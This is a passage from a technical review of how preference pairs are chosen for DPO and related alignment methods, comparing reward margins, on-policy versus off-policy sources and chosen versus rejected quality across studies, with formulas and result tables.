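$$M_{AP} = \frac{1}{\sigma_r}\,\big|r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big| \;-\; \frac{\alpha}{\sigma_\pi}\,\left|\frac{\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{|y_w|}-\frac{\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{|y_l|}\right|$$

Here $|y|$ is the length of a response in tokens, $\sigma_r$ and $\sigma_\pi$ are the standard deviations of the two margins across the dataset, and $\alpha$ sets the relative weight of the margins. The bread pair would rank high because its reward margin is large and its two responses start out equally probable per token, which makes the second term zero.

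Huang and colleagues tested the metric on pairs that SimPO's developers had sampled from the policies themselves. They kept the top 40%, about 24,000 pairs, and trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B on them with SimPO. Training on these pairs instead of a random 40% raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 by 2.5 points for one model and 6.2 for the other, and the Arena-Hard win rate by 4.7 and 7.1. Selecting only for a large reward margin or only for a small log-probability gap also beat random selection, but by less.

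The two absolute values in the formula can keep mislabelled pairs out of the training set. In one pair from the data, the reward model scored the wrong answer 6.2 higher than the right one, while the policy's margin favoured the right answer by 5.5. Without absolute values, the score would be 6.2 + 5.5 = 11.7, nearly seven times the average, and the mislabelled pair would enter the training set. With them, the score is 0.7, which is below average. GPT-4's judgements matched the labels more often on pairs selected this way.

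However, the formula also discards correctly labelled pairs that the policy gets badly wrong. AMaPO and γ-PO have the same ambiguity between a wrong label and a wrong policy.

Huang and colleagues also prove that training on the pair with the largest gap between reward margin and implicit margin needs fewer than half as many steps as training on random pairs. They assume each of $K$ responses to a prompt has its own adjustable score. Let $V$ be the variance of the errors in these scores across the responses. A step of ideal size on a pair reduces $V$ by the squared difference between the pair's two errors, divided by $2K$. This squared difference averages $2V$ for a random pair and is at least $4V$ for the two responses with the most extreme errors, so a step on the extreme pair reduces $V$ by at least twice as much as an average step on a random pair.

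The proof doesn't cover the metric used in practice. Its version of the gap has no separate absolute values, so it gives top priority to the pairs that the practical metric discards, such as the one with 11.7. It also assumes that labels follow the true preferences, in which case a strong disagreement would always be the policy's mistake.

Huang and colleagues' filter may also work because it removes the same kind of odd responses that hurt Xiao and colleagues' widest pairs. A small length-normalised gap means that the policy gives both responses about the same probability per token. If one response is very odd, for instance because it repeats itself, the gap will tend to be large and the filter will drop the pair.

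Their later experiments suggest that a large reward margin alone is an unreliable guide. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 10,000 pairs and then added 10,000 more from one of three sources:

| Added pairs | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|
| Further UltraFeedback prompts, unselected | 42.7 | 35.8 |
| Model-written prompts, largest reward margin | 40.0 | 41.1 |
| Model-written prompts, highest alignment potential | 42.8 | 43.8 |

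The figures are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2. Compared with the unselected pairs, selecting by reward margin raised the win rate by 5 points under SimPO but lowered it by almost 3 under DPO. The comparison changes the prompts as well as the selection rule, so only the last two rows show the effect of the rule alone. In those rows, selecting by alignment potential scored about 2.7 points higher with either loss.

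### Selecting pairs on which two scorers agree

Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Less is More*, also combined two margins, but they wanted both to be large. One is a reward margin from Skywork, a reward model. The other is an implicit margin, without the factor $\beta$, from a separate 3-billion-parameter model that they had trained with DPO on 2,000 random pairs from the dataset. Both margins are signed, so a negative value means that the model scored the rejected response higher than the chosen one.

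They trained Llama-3.2-3B on 2,000 pairs selected in various ways from a summarisation dataset (TL;DR), Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data (HH) and UltraFeedback. The figures are win rates with GPT-4 as the judge:

| Selection rule | TL;DR | HH | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 46.5 | 84.3 | 82.9 |
| Largest reward margin | 66.3 | 82.3 | 91.2 |
| Reward margin near zero | 42.0 | 76.5 | 73.3 |
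| Most negative reward margin | 22.0 | 69.8 | 25.8 |
| Largest implicit margin | 30.8 | 92.3 | 89.8 |
| Implicit margin near zero | 43.0 | 81.3 | 77.1 |
| Both margins combined | 83.3 | 90.3 | 91.7 |
| The whole dataset | 36.8 | 92.0 | 81.0 |

Choosing pairs with reward margins near zero was worse than random selection everywhere. Choosing pairs with large margins from a single scorer was usually better than random, but each scorer failed on one dataset. On TL;DR, for example, choosing the pairs with the largest implicit margins gave 30.8%, well below random selection. The combined rule did not fail on any dataset. The reward and implicit margins are only weakly correlated, which fits the idea that using both corrects some of the errors each makes alone.

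To combine them, Deng and colleagues turn each margin $m_i$ into a rough probability $p_i$ that the label is right, and then multiply the evidence as if the scorers' errors were independent:

$$p_i = \frac{\min(\max(m_i, L), U) - L}{U - L}, \qquad p = \frac{p_1 p_2}{p_1 p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)}$$

The lower limit $L$ is −2, and the upper limit $U$ depends on the data. The rule is meant to mark a pair down if either margin is low, but it does so only near the lower limit. If $U$ is 6, a pair with margins of 3 and 3 gets 0.74, while a pair with margins of 5 and 1 gets 0.81. But if either margin is −2, the result is zero unless the other has reached the upper limit. The rule therefore works mainly as a veto on pairs that are mislabelled according to one scorer.

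Larger experiments with Llama-3-8B used 6,000 selected pairs, a tenth of the data. Across two versions of the model and two datasets, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 1.4 to 4.1 points higher than with the whole dataset. This comparison doesn't separate the quality of the pairs from the length of training, because a full run makes ten times as many updates, and on TL;DR even 2,000 random pairs beat the full set. Random subsets of the same size are a fairer baseline, and the gains over them were larger, at 4.9 to 10.1 points.

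Selection also helped when the data was on-policy and already had wide reward margins. In each of three training rounds, Deng and colleagues sampled fresh responses to 20,000 prompts and paired the best with the worst. Keeping only the 5,000 pairs with the highest combined score raised the final result for Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 44.5% to 48.5%. The selected data didn't make the model's answers longer, so length doesn't explain the gain. Many pairs with a wide margin under one reward model were ambiguous under another, so some of the apparent quality gaps were probably reward-model error.

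One failure in these experiments connects the margin to distance from the policy. Deng and colleagues trained two instruction-tuned models, with $\beta$ at 0.01, on the 6,000 UltraFeedback pairs that had the largest margins under a single scorer. The models began to produce repeated or chaotic text on some prompts, the log-probabilities of both chosen and rejected responses fell sharply, and win rates dropped by more than 10 points.

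UltraFeedback's responses come from other models. When Deng and colleagues used the same $\beta$ on Llama-3-8B-Instruct's own samples, training on 3,000 selected pairs matched training on the whole dataset. Xiao and colleagues also used $\beta = 0.01$ for that policy with on-policy pairs, including those with the widest margins, and saw no collapse. A weak penalty for drift seems to be more dangerous when pairs with wide reward margins are off-policy. However, the runs also differed in how the pairs were selected, and Xiao and colleagues trained for one epoch instead of two, so the comparison is not controlled.

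### How large and small margins can both be best

Huang and colleagues prefer pairs with a small "implicit margin", while Deng and colleagues prefer a large one, but they measure different things. Huang and colleagues use the absolute value of a margin computed from the policy before preference training, so it indicates how differently that policy scores the two texts. Deng and colleagues compute their margin from a model already trained on a sample of the same preferences. That model acts as a second reward model, so a large positive margin is further evidence that the label is right.

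A preference pair should have a large margin under any scorer that accurately measures the preference in question, so that the label is reliable. It should also have a small margin under the policy being trained, so that the policy still has something to learn from it. A pair can easily meet both conditions, but no pair stays valuable permanently because the policy's margin changes as it learns.

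Deng and colleagues' results give some support to this dependence on the model. One of their rules kept pairs whose responses had nearly equal scores on a measure of how much the prompt helps a model predict the response. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, this small-gap rule beat random selection by 5.5 points on UltraFeedback and 3.4 on the model's own samples. For the version without Meta's instruction tuning, it beat random selection by 1.6 points on UltraFeedback but trailed it by 0.5 on the same samples. The stronger model may already make the obvious distinctions and have more to gain from training on fine ones, though four comparisons are weak evidence.

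## Experiments that compare on-policy with off-policy pairs

Researchers test on-policy consistency directly by changing the source of both responses in a pair while keeping the loss the same. Two studies from 2024 did much to make the policy's own samples the default choice. Later work found that the better source depends on the model and the task.

### Two studies from 2024

*Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024) tested how much the freshness of samples matters. In each iteration, the policy generates a batch of responses, a reward model scores them, and the policy is updated once on each group of 64. With a batch of 64, every update uses samples from the current policy, but with a batch of 256, the fourth update uses samples from a policy three updates old.

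In one artificial task, the reward favoured very short responses, which the starting policy rarely wrote. Smaller batches, which kept the samples fresher, reached a higher true reward in fewer steps. When the reward favoured responses of average length, which the policy already wrote, batch size made almost no difference. This agrees with coverage theory, in which fresh samples help most when the policy starts far from its target. Fresh samples also did better in a more realistic test with Pythia-1.4B, a small open model.

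These tests compare the policy's newer samples with its older ones, so they reveal little about text from other models. Tajwar and colleagues also compared DPO on fresh samples with DPO on a fixed dataset. Fresh samples again did better when the target was far away, but the labels also differed, because a learned reward model labelled the fresh pairs.

One of their observations supports using other models' text. When they trained Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback, the log-probability of the chosen responses rose and that of the rejected ones fell. Both fell when they trained Pythia-1.4B on AlpacaFarm, another preference benchmark. They think this is because UltraFeedback pairs responses from models of unequal ability, so the two responses resemble each other less. That would reduce gradient entanglement, though Mistral-7B's larger size may also have helped.

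Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, ran a more tightly controlled comparison. An 11-billion-parameter preference model, used in place of human raters, labelled the response pairs in four public datasets. The offline method trained a 770-million-parameter policy on those pairs. The online method sampled new pairs from the policy at every step and labelled them with a smaller preference model trained on the same data. Both methods used the IPO loss.

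At the same KL divergence from the starting policy, the online policies usually had the higher win rate, and their best win rate was higher on all four datasets. The offline pairs had the better labels, which came from the same large model that judged the final policies, so label quality can't explain the online policies' advantage.

Tang and colleagues saved every pair from an online run (4,000 batches of 32) and trained a new policy on the same pairs in random order. The responses, labels and reward margins were identical, but the pairs no longer matched the current policy's outputs. On three of the four datasets, the new policy did little better than an ordinary offline one. Light shuffling did no harm, so samples can be somewhat out of date. Few experiments isolate on-policy consistency this cleanly, although shuffling also moves some of the online policy's weak early samples to the end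 of training.

Tang and colleagues tested whether better responses would close the gap. They sampled both responses in each pair from the finished online policies, which had very high win rates, and trained the starting policy on those pairs. It improved only slightly, so good responses alone weren't enough. However, two responses from a highly trained policy may be nearly equal in quality, and the experiment did not hold the reward margin fixed.

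The offline policies ranked 60 to 70% of the dataset's pairs correctly, as judged by the sign of the implicit margin. The online policies ranked slightly under 50% correctly but wrote better answers. A policy can therefore increase its implicit margins on a fixed set of pairs without writing much better answers.

The starting policies had already undergone supervised training on all the responses in these datasets. The offline text was therefore probably more familiar to them than UltraFeedback's answers are to a typical policy, so the study mainly concerns data that becomes off-policy as the policy changes during training.

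### A policy that learned more from other models

In *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025; not the group that developed γ-PO) compared the policy's own samples with other models' text on three policies. Llama-3-8B-Instruct had already had preference training at Meta. The version of Zephyr-7B they used is Mistral-7B with supervised fine-tuning only. They gave Phi-2, which has 2.7 billion parameters, the same kind of fine-tuning themselves.

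The off-policy pairs came from UltraFeedback, and the on-policy pairs were two responses sampled from the current policy for each of the same prompts. PairRM labelled both sets. Each policy was trained with DPO for one epoch, with $\beta = 0.01$, and then for a second epoch on either off-policy pairs or freshly sampled on-policy pairs. The table shows the change in length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, in percentage points.

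| Policy | Win rate before the round | Off-policy pairs | On-policy pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, first round | 24.59 | +3.14 | +9.45 |
| Llama-3, after an off-policy round | 27.73 | +0.10 | +12.84 |
| Llama-3, after an on-policy round | 34.04 | +2.32 | +10.48 |
| Zephyr, first round | 8.12 | +12.65 | +5.58 |
| Zephyr, after an off-policy round | 20.77 | +3.00 | +12.51 |
| Zephyr, after an on-policy round | 13.70 | +8.52 | +5.46 |
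| Phi-2, first round | 5.81 | +0.16 | −1.60 |
| Phi-2, after an off-policy round | 5.97 | +0.47 | −1.05 |
| Phi-2, after an on-policy round | 4.21 | +1.52 | +1.34 |

Llama-3 always learned more from its own (on-policy) samples. Zephyr at first gained more than twice as much from other models' (off-policy) text, but after one round of training on that text, it gained four times as much from its own samples as from more off-policy text. Zephyr reached 33.3% when off-policy training came first, but only 22.2% when the order was reversed.

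The Phi-2 results are weaker evidence. At win rates near 5%, each score has a standard error of up to 0.8 points, so most of the changes in its scores could be noise.

Sun and colleagues explain the pattern with two stages of training. In the "preference injection" stage, the policy rarely writes good answers, so its own samples contain little worth reinforcing and training requires varied examples from other sources. In the "preference fine-tuning" stage, the policy can already write good answers, and data quality matters more than variety. On this account, Llama-3 began in the second stage, Zephyr entered it after a round of off-policy training, and Phi-2 remained in the first.

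### Quality, length and margin change with the source

The table alone can't establish that diversity helps early and quality helps late, because the two kinds of pair differ in several ways.

The models also differed in answer length. Zephyr's answers averaged 824 characters before preference training, 1,903 after an off-policy round and 1,278 after an on-policy one. Llama-3's already averaged 1,924 before preference training. When asked to complete "She was wearing a ____ dress", the original Zephyr answered "Red", but after two off-policy rounds it listed ten options. A policy that almost always writes one word can't easily learn to write fuller answers from its own samples. The benchmark corrects for length, but a model that learns to write fuller answers can still score higher because of their content.

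The reward margin probably differed too. Each UltraFeedback pair consists of the answer GPT-4 rated best among four models' answers and a random one of the other three. Each on-policy pair consisted of two ordinary samples from one model at a temperature of 0.7, which are likely to be closer in quality. Such pairs are also a weak form of on-policy data, since Xiao and colleagues got much better results from the best and worst of five samples.

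Sun and colleagues trained Zephyr on pairs sampled from Llama-3-8B-Instruct to separate the effect of the data's properties from the effect of its source. Llama's answers were of higher quality than UltraFeedback's chosen ones, with a length-corrected win rate of 58.8% as judged by GPT-4.

| Source of both responses | Zephyr, first round | Zephyr, after an off-policy round |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback's models | +12.65 | +3.00 |
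| Llama-3 | +5.41 | +8.55 |
| Zephyr itself | +5.58 | +12.51 |

In the first round, Llama's pairs were off-policy and well written, but they helped no more than Zephyr's own, so UltraFeedback's usefulness did not come from being off-policy. Sun and colleagues credit its greater diversity, but they measure diversity as the average log-probability gap, which tends to be near zero for two samples from one model, however varied they are. Pairs from several models did have an advantage, which might have come from variety, a wider reward margin or a clearer training signal about format.

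In the second round, Llama's pairs overtook UltraFeedback's, which fits the claim that quality matters more at that point. Yet Zephyr gained a further 4 points from its own samples, even though Zephyr's win rate at that stage (20.8%) was below Llama's (24.6%). This suggests that on-policy consistency has some value of its own. The evidence is fragile, because the two resulting models both scored 37% without the length correction.

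### Measuring the boundary between the stages

Sun and colleagues offer a test that tells a developer which kind of pair to use next:

1. Take a set of prompts for which off-policy pairs exist. They used 2,000 from UltraFeedback.
2. Sample two responses to each prompt from the current policy.
3. Have the preference model compare each of these with each of the two off-policy responses, which gives four comparisons per prompt.
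4. Count the wins. If the off-policy responses win more often, the policy is in the injection stage and should train on them. Otherwise it should train on its own samples.

They estimate the cost at 3.2% of one training epoch. Their justification starts from an ideal text distribution $\pi_G$, defined so that its log-probabilities reproduce the true preferences:

$$P^*(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(\log\pi_G(y_1\mid x) - \log\pi_G(y_2\mid x)\big)$$

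A source resembles $\pi_G$ if it assigns a higher probability to the preferred response than to the other one. Checking this for UltraFeedback would require probabilities from all the models that generated its responses, so Sun and colleagues assume that each source assigns a higher probability to its own responses than to the other source's. The policy's ranking then matches the preference model's exactly when the preference model ranks the policy's response higher, so the measure reduces to a win rate. For the policies, the assumption held in 84 to 97% of comparisons.

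The test thus measures which source produces better answers. The mathematics does not show that this source also provides better training data. Tang and colleagues' pairs from the finished online policies are a counterexample, because the starting policy learned little from them even though the answers were excellent.

Overall, the test picked the better source of pairs in 14 of 15 cases. Llama-3's samples won 62–69% of comparisons with off-policy responses at its three starting points, and Phi-2's won 23–25%. (The paper's formula for this score counts the off-policy wins, but the reported values make sense only as the policy's share.) Sun and colleagues added Qwen2.5-1.5B and Pythia-6.9B, which lost most comparisons and always did better with off-policy pairs.

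The exception was Zephyr after an on-policy round. Its samples won 58% of comparisons with UltraFeedback's chosen and rejected answers, but off-policy pairs helped it more. Sun and colleagues suggest that its answers were in fact worse than UltraFeedback's, since they won only 46% of comparisons in a separate test judged by GPT-4. But that test compared them only with the chosen answers, so the two results are compatible.

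A simpler rule, training on the policy's own samples whenever its win rate exceeds 17%, would have been right in all 15 cases, which is at least as good as the boundary test. This threshold was chosen after the fact, but the result shows that the data do little to distinguish the boundary test from the general observation that stronger models learn more from their own samples. Nine of the 15 cases also come from three weak models with win rates below 10%.

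The pattern was similar with SLiC-HF, a loss that stops training on a pair once its log-probability gap passes a fixed target margin, with one exception. After an off-policy round, the test indicated on-policy pairs for Llama-3, but training on them cut its win rate from 28.9% to 12.7%. Sun and colleagues saw no such drop with DPO and do not establish its cause.

### Differences between tasks, and mixtures

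The better source may also depend on what the developer wants the model to do. In *SIMPLEMIX*, Li and Khashabi (2025) used DPO to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on either off-policy pairs from UltraFeedback or on-policy pairs made from the model's own highest-scored and lowest-scored samples. The same Skywork reward model labelled both sets. On AlpacaEval 2, the win rate with on-policy pairs was 5.7 points higher for mathematics and 7.0 points higher for coding. Off-policy pairs did better by 2.9 points for creative writing and 3.3 points for personal recommendations. The advantage of on-policy pairs did not grow with answer length.

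Li and Khashabi conclude that on-policy data suits tasks with checkable answers and off-policy data suits tasks where people's tastes differ. The idea is reasonable, but the evidence comes from small categories within an 805-prompt benchmark. If a category had 100 prompts, each win rate would have a standard error of about 4 points, so the results could easily be due to chance, particularly for open-ended tasks.

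Their mixture has firmer support. It draws equally on on-policy and off-policy data and keeps the total number of pairs the same. They tested it on two policies with prompts from UltraFeedback and from HelpSteer2, another public preference dataset. The figures are length-controlled win rates:

| Policy and prompts | Before training | Off-policy | On-policy | Half of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3, UltraFeedback | 8.5 | 14.2 | 15.2 | 20.6 |
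| Tülu 3, HelpSteer2 | 8.5 | 14.7 | 15.3 | 21.1 |
| Llama-3.1, UltraFeedback | 24.4 | 27.9 | 27.3 | 29.4 |
| Llama-3.1, HelpSteer2 | 24.4 | 24.8 | 25.1 | 29.1 |

The mixture scored highest in every row, and He and colleagues also found mixed pairs best at equal reward margins. Li and Khashabi's headline average gain of 6.03 points matches only the Tülu rows. For Llama-3.1, the average gain over a single source is 3.0 points.

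Models trained on on-policy and off-policy pairs scored within a point of each other throughout this table. In Sun and colleagues' first round, however, Llama-3 gained three times as much from on-policy pairs as from off-policy pairs. The two studies used neighbouring versions of Llama but different labellers and training settings. Such choices evidently affect the comparison a great deal, and Li and Khashabi warn that better tuning might change their result.

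They also tested whether the mixture works because it is more varied. Sampling from Llama-3.1 at higher temperatures did not help, with a win rate of 26.9% at a temperature of 1 and 26.2% at 3. Prompting the model for different answers reduced the win rate to 21.4%. Variety therefore does not help when it lowers quality. But the reward model scored the mixture's responses far higher than the policy's samples at a temperature of 1 (−3.4 against −9.4 on average), so the mixture's advantage may come from quality.

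Li and Khashabi also compared reward margin and on-policy consistency as criteria for selecting pairs. They kept between 10 and 50% of UltraFeedback's pairs, choosing those with the highest total reward, the largest reward margin, the highest log-probability under the policy or the least similar responses. Selecting by total reward, which reflects the quality of both responses, gave the best model at every size except 50%. The test is somewhat unfair to on-policy consistency, because they added up log-probabilities without dividing by length, which favours short responses. When they mixed the highest-reward 40% of UltraFeedback with an equal amount of on-policy data, the win rate rose further.

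### A shortcut in safety training

Pairs from several models can have a large gap between chosen and rejected responses that has little to do with what the training is meant to teach. *More is Less* (2025) reports such a case in safety training with DPO. Data from several models improved scores on general tests of knowledge and reasoning, such as MMLU and TruthfulQA, but the policy was safest when it generated both the chosen and the rejected responses itself. Using stronger models made it less safe, whether they supplied the chosen responses or were part of a larger pool of models.

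The paper attributes this to chosen and rejected responses from different models being easy to separate linearly, which means that a weighted sum of a few measurable features can tell them apart. Suppose the stronger model declines harmful requests in a polished, sympathetic paragraph and the policy's rejected answers are blunt. The policy can then reduce the loss by adopting the polished tone. He and colleagues suspected the same kind of shortcut when the chosen responses always came from other models. Once tone alone has separated a pair, that pair has little weight left in training, so the policy learns little from it about what to refuse.

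When the policy writes both responses, tone is a much poorer guide to the label, so training has to rely more on content. A real and obvious difference in safety would also make responses easy to separate, so easy separation doesn't prove that the policy learned a shortcut. But the policy trained on easily separated pairs became less safe than one trained on its own, less separable pairs, which is evidence that it learned the wrong thing.

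## Experiments that change only one side of the pair

The two responses in a pair can differ in how close they are to the policy. A stronger model can write the chosen response while the policy writes the rejected one, or the policy can write the chosen response while a weaker model writes the rejected one. Most of the experiments above change both sources together, so it is impossible to tell which response affected the results. Several studies therefore hold one side fixed and vary the other.

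### Better chosen responses or worse rejected ones

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, used a reward model to rank five responses to each prompt, then trained the supervised fine-tuned version of Tülu 3 with DPO on different pairings of these responses. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for prompts from UltraFeedback and from Open Assistant 2, a smaller public dataset.

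| Chosen | Rejected | UltraFeedback | Open Assistant 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | – | 12.7 | 12.7 |
| Best | High | 33.6 | 19.6 |
| Best | Medium | 34.2 | 19.3 |
| Best | Low | 34.5 | 19.2 |
| Best | Worst | 36.5 | 20.9 |
| High | Worst | 30.9 | 17.4 |
| Medium | Worst | 26.7 | 17.0 |
| Low | Worst | 25.8 | 15.2 |

Improving the chosen response from low to best raised the win rate by 10.7 points on UltraFeedback, while lowering the rejected response from high to worst raised it by only 2.9 points. Both changes widen the reward margin, so the margin alone can't predict the result.

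Another experiment varied the reward margin and the quality of the chosen responses separately. When the chosen responses were identical, widening the average margin from 1.9 to 3.5 added 1.4 points, and widening it from 1.3 to 4.5 added 0.8. When the margin was nearly constant, raising the average score of the chosen responses by 2 to 3 reward points added 7 to 9 points.

The theory behind this result is less convincing than the data. Pan and colleagues derive the formula given earlier for perfect DPO training, in which the trained policy is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(P/Q)^{1/\beta}$, where $P$ and $Q$ are the distributions of the chosen and rejected responses. They conclude that the quality of the chosen responses limits the result. If the reference policy generates the rejected responses, the trained policy is exactly $P$ when $\beta$ is 1. But at the more usual $\beta = 0.1$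 it is proportional to $P^{10}/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^{9}$, which can be much further from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ than $P$ is.

Their better argument is that some changes to $Q$ have almost no effect. If two sources of rejected responses differ only in text that rarely appears in chosen responses, training moves the policy away from that text in both cases. This would explain why making a bad rejected response even worse has so little effect. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Bai and colleagues, 2025) also supports the emphasis on chosen quality. In its simplified model, more frequent high-quality responses strengthen the gradient.

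In *Rethinking DPO*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) argue that rejected responses dominate the DPO loss and keep it from raising the probability of the chosen ones. This is compatible with Pan and colleagues' results, because rejected responses can cause much of the change in the policy during training even if their exact quality has little effect on how good the policy becomes.

### Fixed chosen responses with fresh samples from the policy

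Pan and colleagues also analyse a case in which the chosen responses stay fixed and the current policy writes a new rejected response at every step. The gradient of a log-probability averages to zero over the policy's own samples, so the rejected responses cancel out to first order. Replacing $\sigma(-m)$ by $1/2 - m/4$, which is accurate for small implicit margins, gives an average step of roughly

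$$\frac{\beta}{2}\,\mathbb{E}[g_w] \;-\; \frac{\beta^2}{4}\,\nabla_\theta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The first term is supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses, and the second pulls the policy back towards the reference. This version of DPO scored 37.6% on UltraFeedback, compared with 35.8% for plain fine-tuning on the same chosen responses. On Open Assistant 2, the scores were 19.0% and 18.7%.

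Pan and colleagues found that mixing a few of the policy's own rejected responses into data from other models helped. With good chosen responses, a 10% share raised the win rate from 34.5% to 39.4%, a larger gain than the whole effect of rejected quality in the table above. With poor chosen responses, the win rate rose only from 25.8% to 27.7%. Doubling the share to 20% gave no further improvement, and accuracy on TruthfulQA fell by about 2 points in the runs with good chosen responses.

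### Learning from two weak responses

In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) propose that a model can learn from pairs in which both responses are worse than its own, as long as one is better than the other. If so, the quality of the chosen response does not strictly limit what the model can learn. Their "delta" is a reward margin, usually averaged over many pairs.

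In the simplest experiment, quality is the number of bold section headings in an answer. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct initially wrote 5.9 headings on average. After supervised fine-tuning on answers with three headings, it wrote 4.4. After DPO with three-heading answers as chosen and two-heading answers as rejected, it wrote 81.1. Reversing the labels reduced the average to 1.1. When the chosen and rejected answers both had three headings, the average was 6.1.

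The formula for perfect DPO training explains how a policy can overshoot its data. Suppose the policy mentions yeast in 50% of its answers about bread, the chosen source in 20% and the rejected source in 10%. Fine-tuning on the chosen answers would pull the policy down towards 20%. But the chosen source's odds of mentioning yeast are 2.25 times the rejected source's, so at $\beta = 0.1$ perfect DPO training would multiply the policy's odds by $2.25^{10}$, or about 3,300. The policy would then mention yeast in 99.97% of its answers. The 81 headings show how the same effect can make an answer worse, by turning nearly every word into a heading.

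Gains in general ability were much smaller. Geng and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to prefer its own answers to those of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, so the chosen responses were on-policy and the rejected ones were not. Its average over eight benchmarks rose from 63.9 to 64.3. Fine-tuning on its own answers lowered the average to 62.7, and DPO with reversed labels lowered it to 63.2.

In their main experiment, Geng and colleagues replaced the preference data of Tülu 3. The original data uses answers from models as large as 72 billion parameters, with GPT-4o as the judge. The replacement data takes every chosen answer from one small model and every rejected answer from an even smaller one, without a judge. The reported results are averages over 11 benchmarks.

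| Training data for Tülu 3 (8B) | Chosen model's own average | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 preference data | – | 63.0 |

The best small-model dataset matched the original. Calling Qwen2.5-3B "weak" needs qualification, because its average is about the same as the starting policy's, but it scores 63.1 on the MATH benchmark, where the policy scores 31.2. Part of the improvement could come from imitating a model that is better at mathematics. The clearest evidence for the hypothesis is on individual tasks. Llama 3.2 3B scores slightly below the policy on school mathematics (75.7 against 76.0), yet training on its answers raised the policy to 81.5.

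Geng and colleagues then tried all 21 pairings of seven Qwen2.5 models. Results improved with the reward margin until it reached about 0.55 on GPT-4o's five-point scale, and then levelled off. Better chosen responses also stopped helping much once the model that wrote them was about as good as the policy. The policy got worse in two pairings, where the 72B model wrote the chosen responses and the 32B or 14B model wrote the rejected ones. Both the 32B and 14B models were far better than the policy, so training lowered the probability of good answers, as in Xiao and colleagues' worst small-margin pairs.

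Pan and colleagues started from the same policy and found no such levelling off for chosen quality, but they based this conclusion largely on AlpacaEval 2. Geng and colleagues' small-model datasets also produced widely different scores on that benchmark, from 15.8% to 36.1%. On MMLU and school mathematics, Pan and colleagues' UltraFeedback models scored within about 3 points of each other. Much of the disagreement about absolute quality therefore comes from differences between benchmarks.

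### What the theory of weak pairs guarantees

Geng and colleagues prove a version of their hypothesis for logistic regression, where a model is a direction in a $d$-dimensional space and classifies points by which side of a plane they fall on. Two teachers label random points, and the student learns to prefer the stronger teacher's labels. The average update is proportional to

$$\frac{\theta_c}{\|\theta_c\|} - \frac{\theta_r}{\|\theta_r\|}$$

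where $\theta_c$ and $\theta_r$ are the stronger and weaker teacher. The stronger teacher points more nearly in the true direction, so the difference always has a positive component along it. The rest of the difference comes from the teachers' errors, which can amplify the student's own. In a high-dimensional space, two unrelated errors are almost perpendicular, so this rarely does much harm. For a student that is 80% accurate and teachers that are 70% and 60% accurate, at least 90% of teacher pairs improve the student once $d$ exceeds 2,000.

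The guaranteed improvement can be tiny. If all three models' errors are perpendicular, the best accuracy the student can reach along this path is 80.2%. If the weaker teacher makes the same kind of mistakes as the student, subtracting the weaker teacher cancels those mistakes, and the student can reach about 87%. The theory therefore gives a reason to prefer rejected responses that contain the policy's own errors.

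Later experiments complicate the idea that the model learns from a quality gap. In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model from Nvidia's Nemotron family. They kept the source of the rejected responses fixed and used increasingly capable models to generate the chosen ones. Although the training problems were mathematical, mathematics scores hardly changed, while science and code scores rose steadily.

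They also sampled both responses from one smaller model and tried all four combinations of right and wrong answers. Mathematics accuracy rose from 71.1% to between 71.9% and 73.0%, even when the chosen answer was wrong and the rejected one right. Either the reasoning contains useful differences that don't show up in the final answer, or almost any DPO training adds a point or two.

A gap between two models does not always help. In *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026), training Qwen3-8B on pairs from a 7B and a 3B search model of the same family lowered its score on MuSiQue, a test of multi-step questions, by 1.3 points.

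### Rejected responses from smaller models

Developers who train a small "student" model on a "teacher" model's answers often add a preference stage, with the teacher's answer as chosen and the student's own as rejected. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue for this pairing in *SODA* because the student's own answers show what it gets wrong, whereas a generic bad answer may be unlike anything it would produce. SODA samples the student's answers once, before any fine-tuning. It matched or beat an adversarial training method in 15 of 16 settings and trained ten times faster, but that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using the student's own answers as the rejected ones.

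Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Smaller Models, Better Rejects*, isolated the effect of the rejected response's source. They first trained each student, a Qwen2.5 model with 7 to 72 billion parameters, on GPT-4o's solutions to about 76,000 programming problems. They then ran DPO on 24,248 other problems. The chosen response was a GPT-4o solution that passed all unit tests, and the rejected response was a solution that failed at least one. Only the model that wrote the failed solution varied. It was a smaller Qwen2.5 model, the student before any of this training, or the student at the start of DPO, which is the only exactly on-policy source.

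The table gives the percentage of 5,000 new problems solved. "Sampled" is the average over four random samples at a temperature of 0.6, and "greedy" means the model always takes its most likely token. The third column is for students that continued supervised training on only the chosen solutions.

| Student | Decoding | Chosen solutions only | Own, current | Own, original | Smaller models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
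| 7B | Sampled | 56.3 | 52.7 | 54.6 | 57.4–58.5 |
| 14B | Sampled | 60.9 | 58.2 | 59.6 | 61.6–62.6 |
| 32B | Sampled | 64.5 | 63.1 | 63.9 | 64.7–65.5 |
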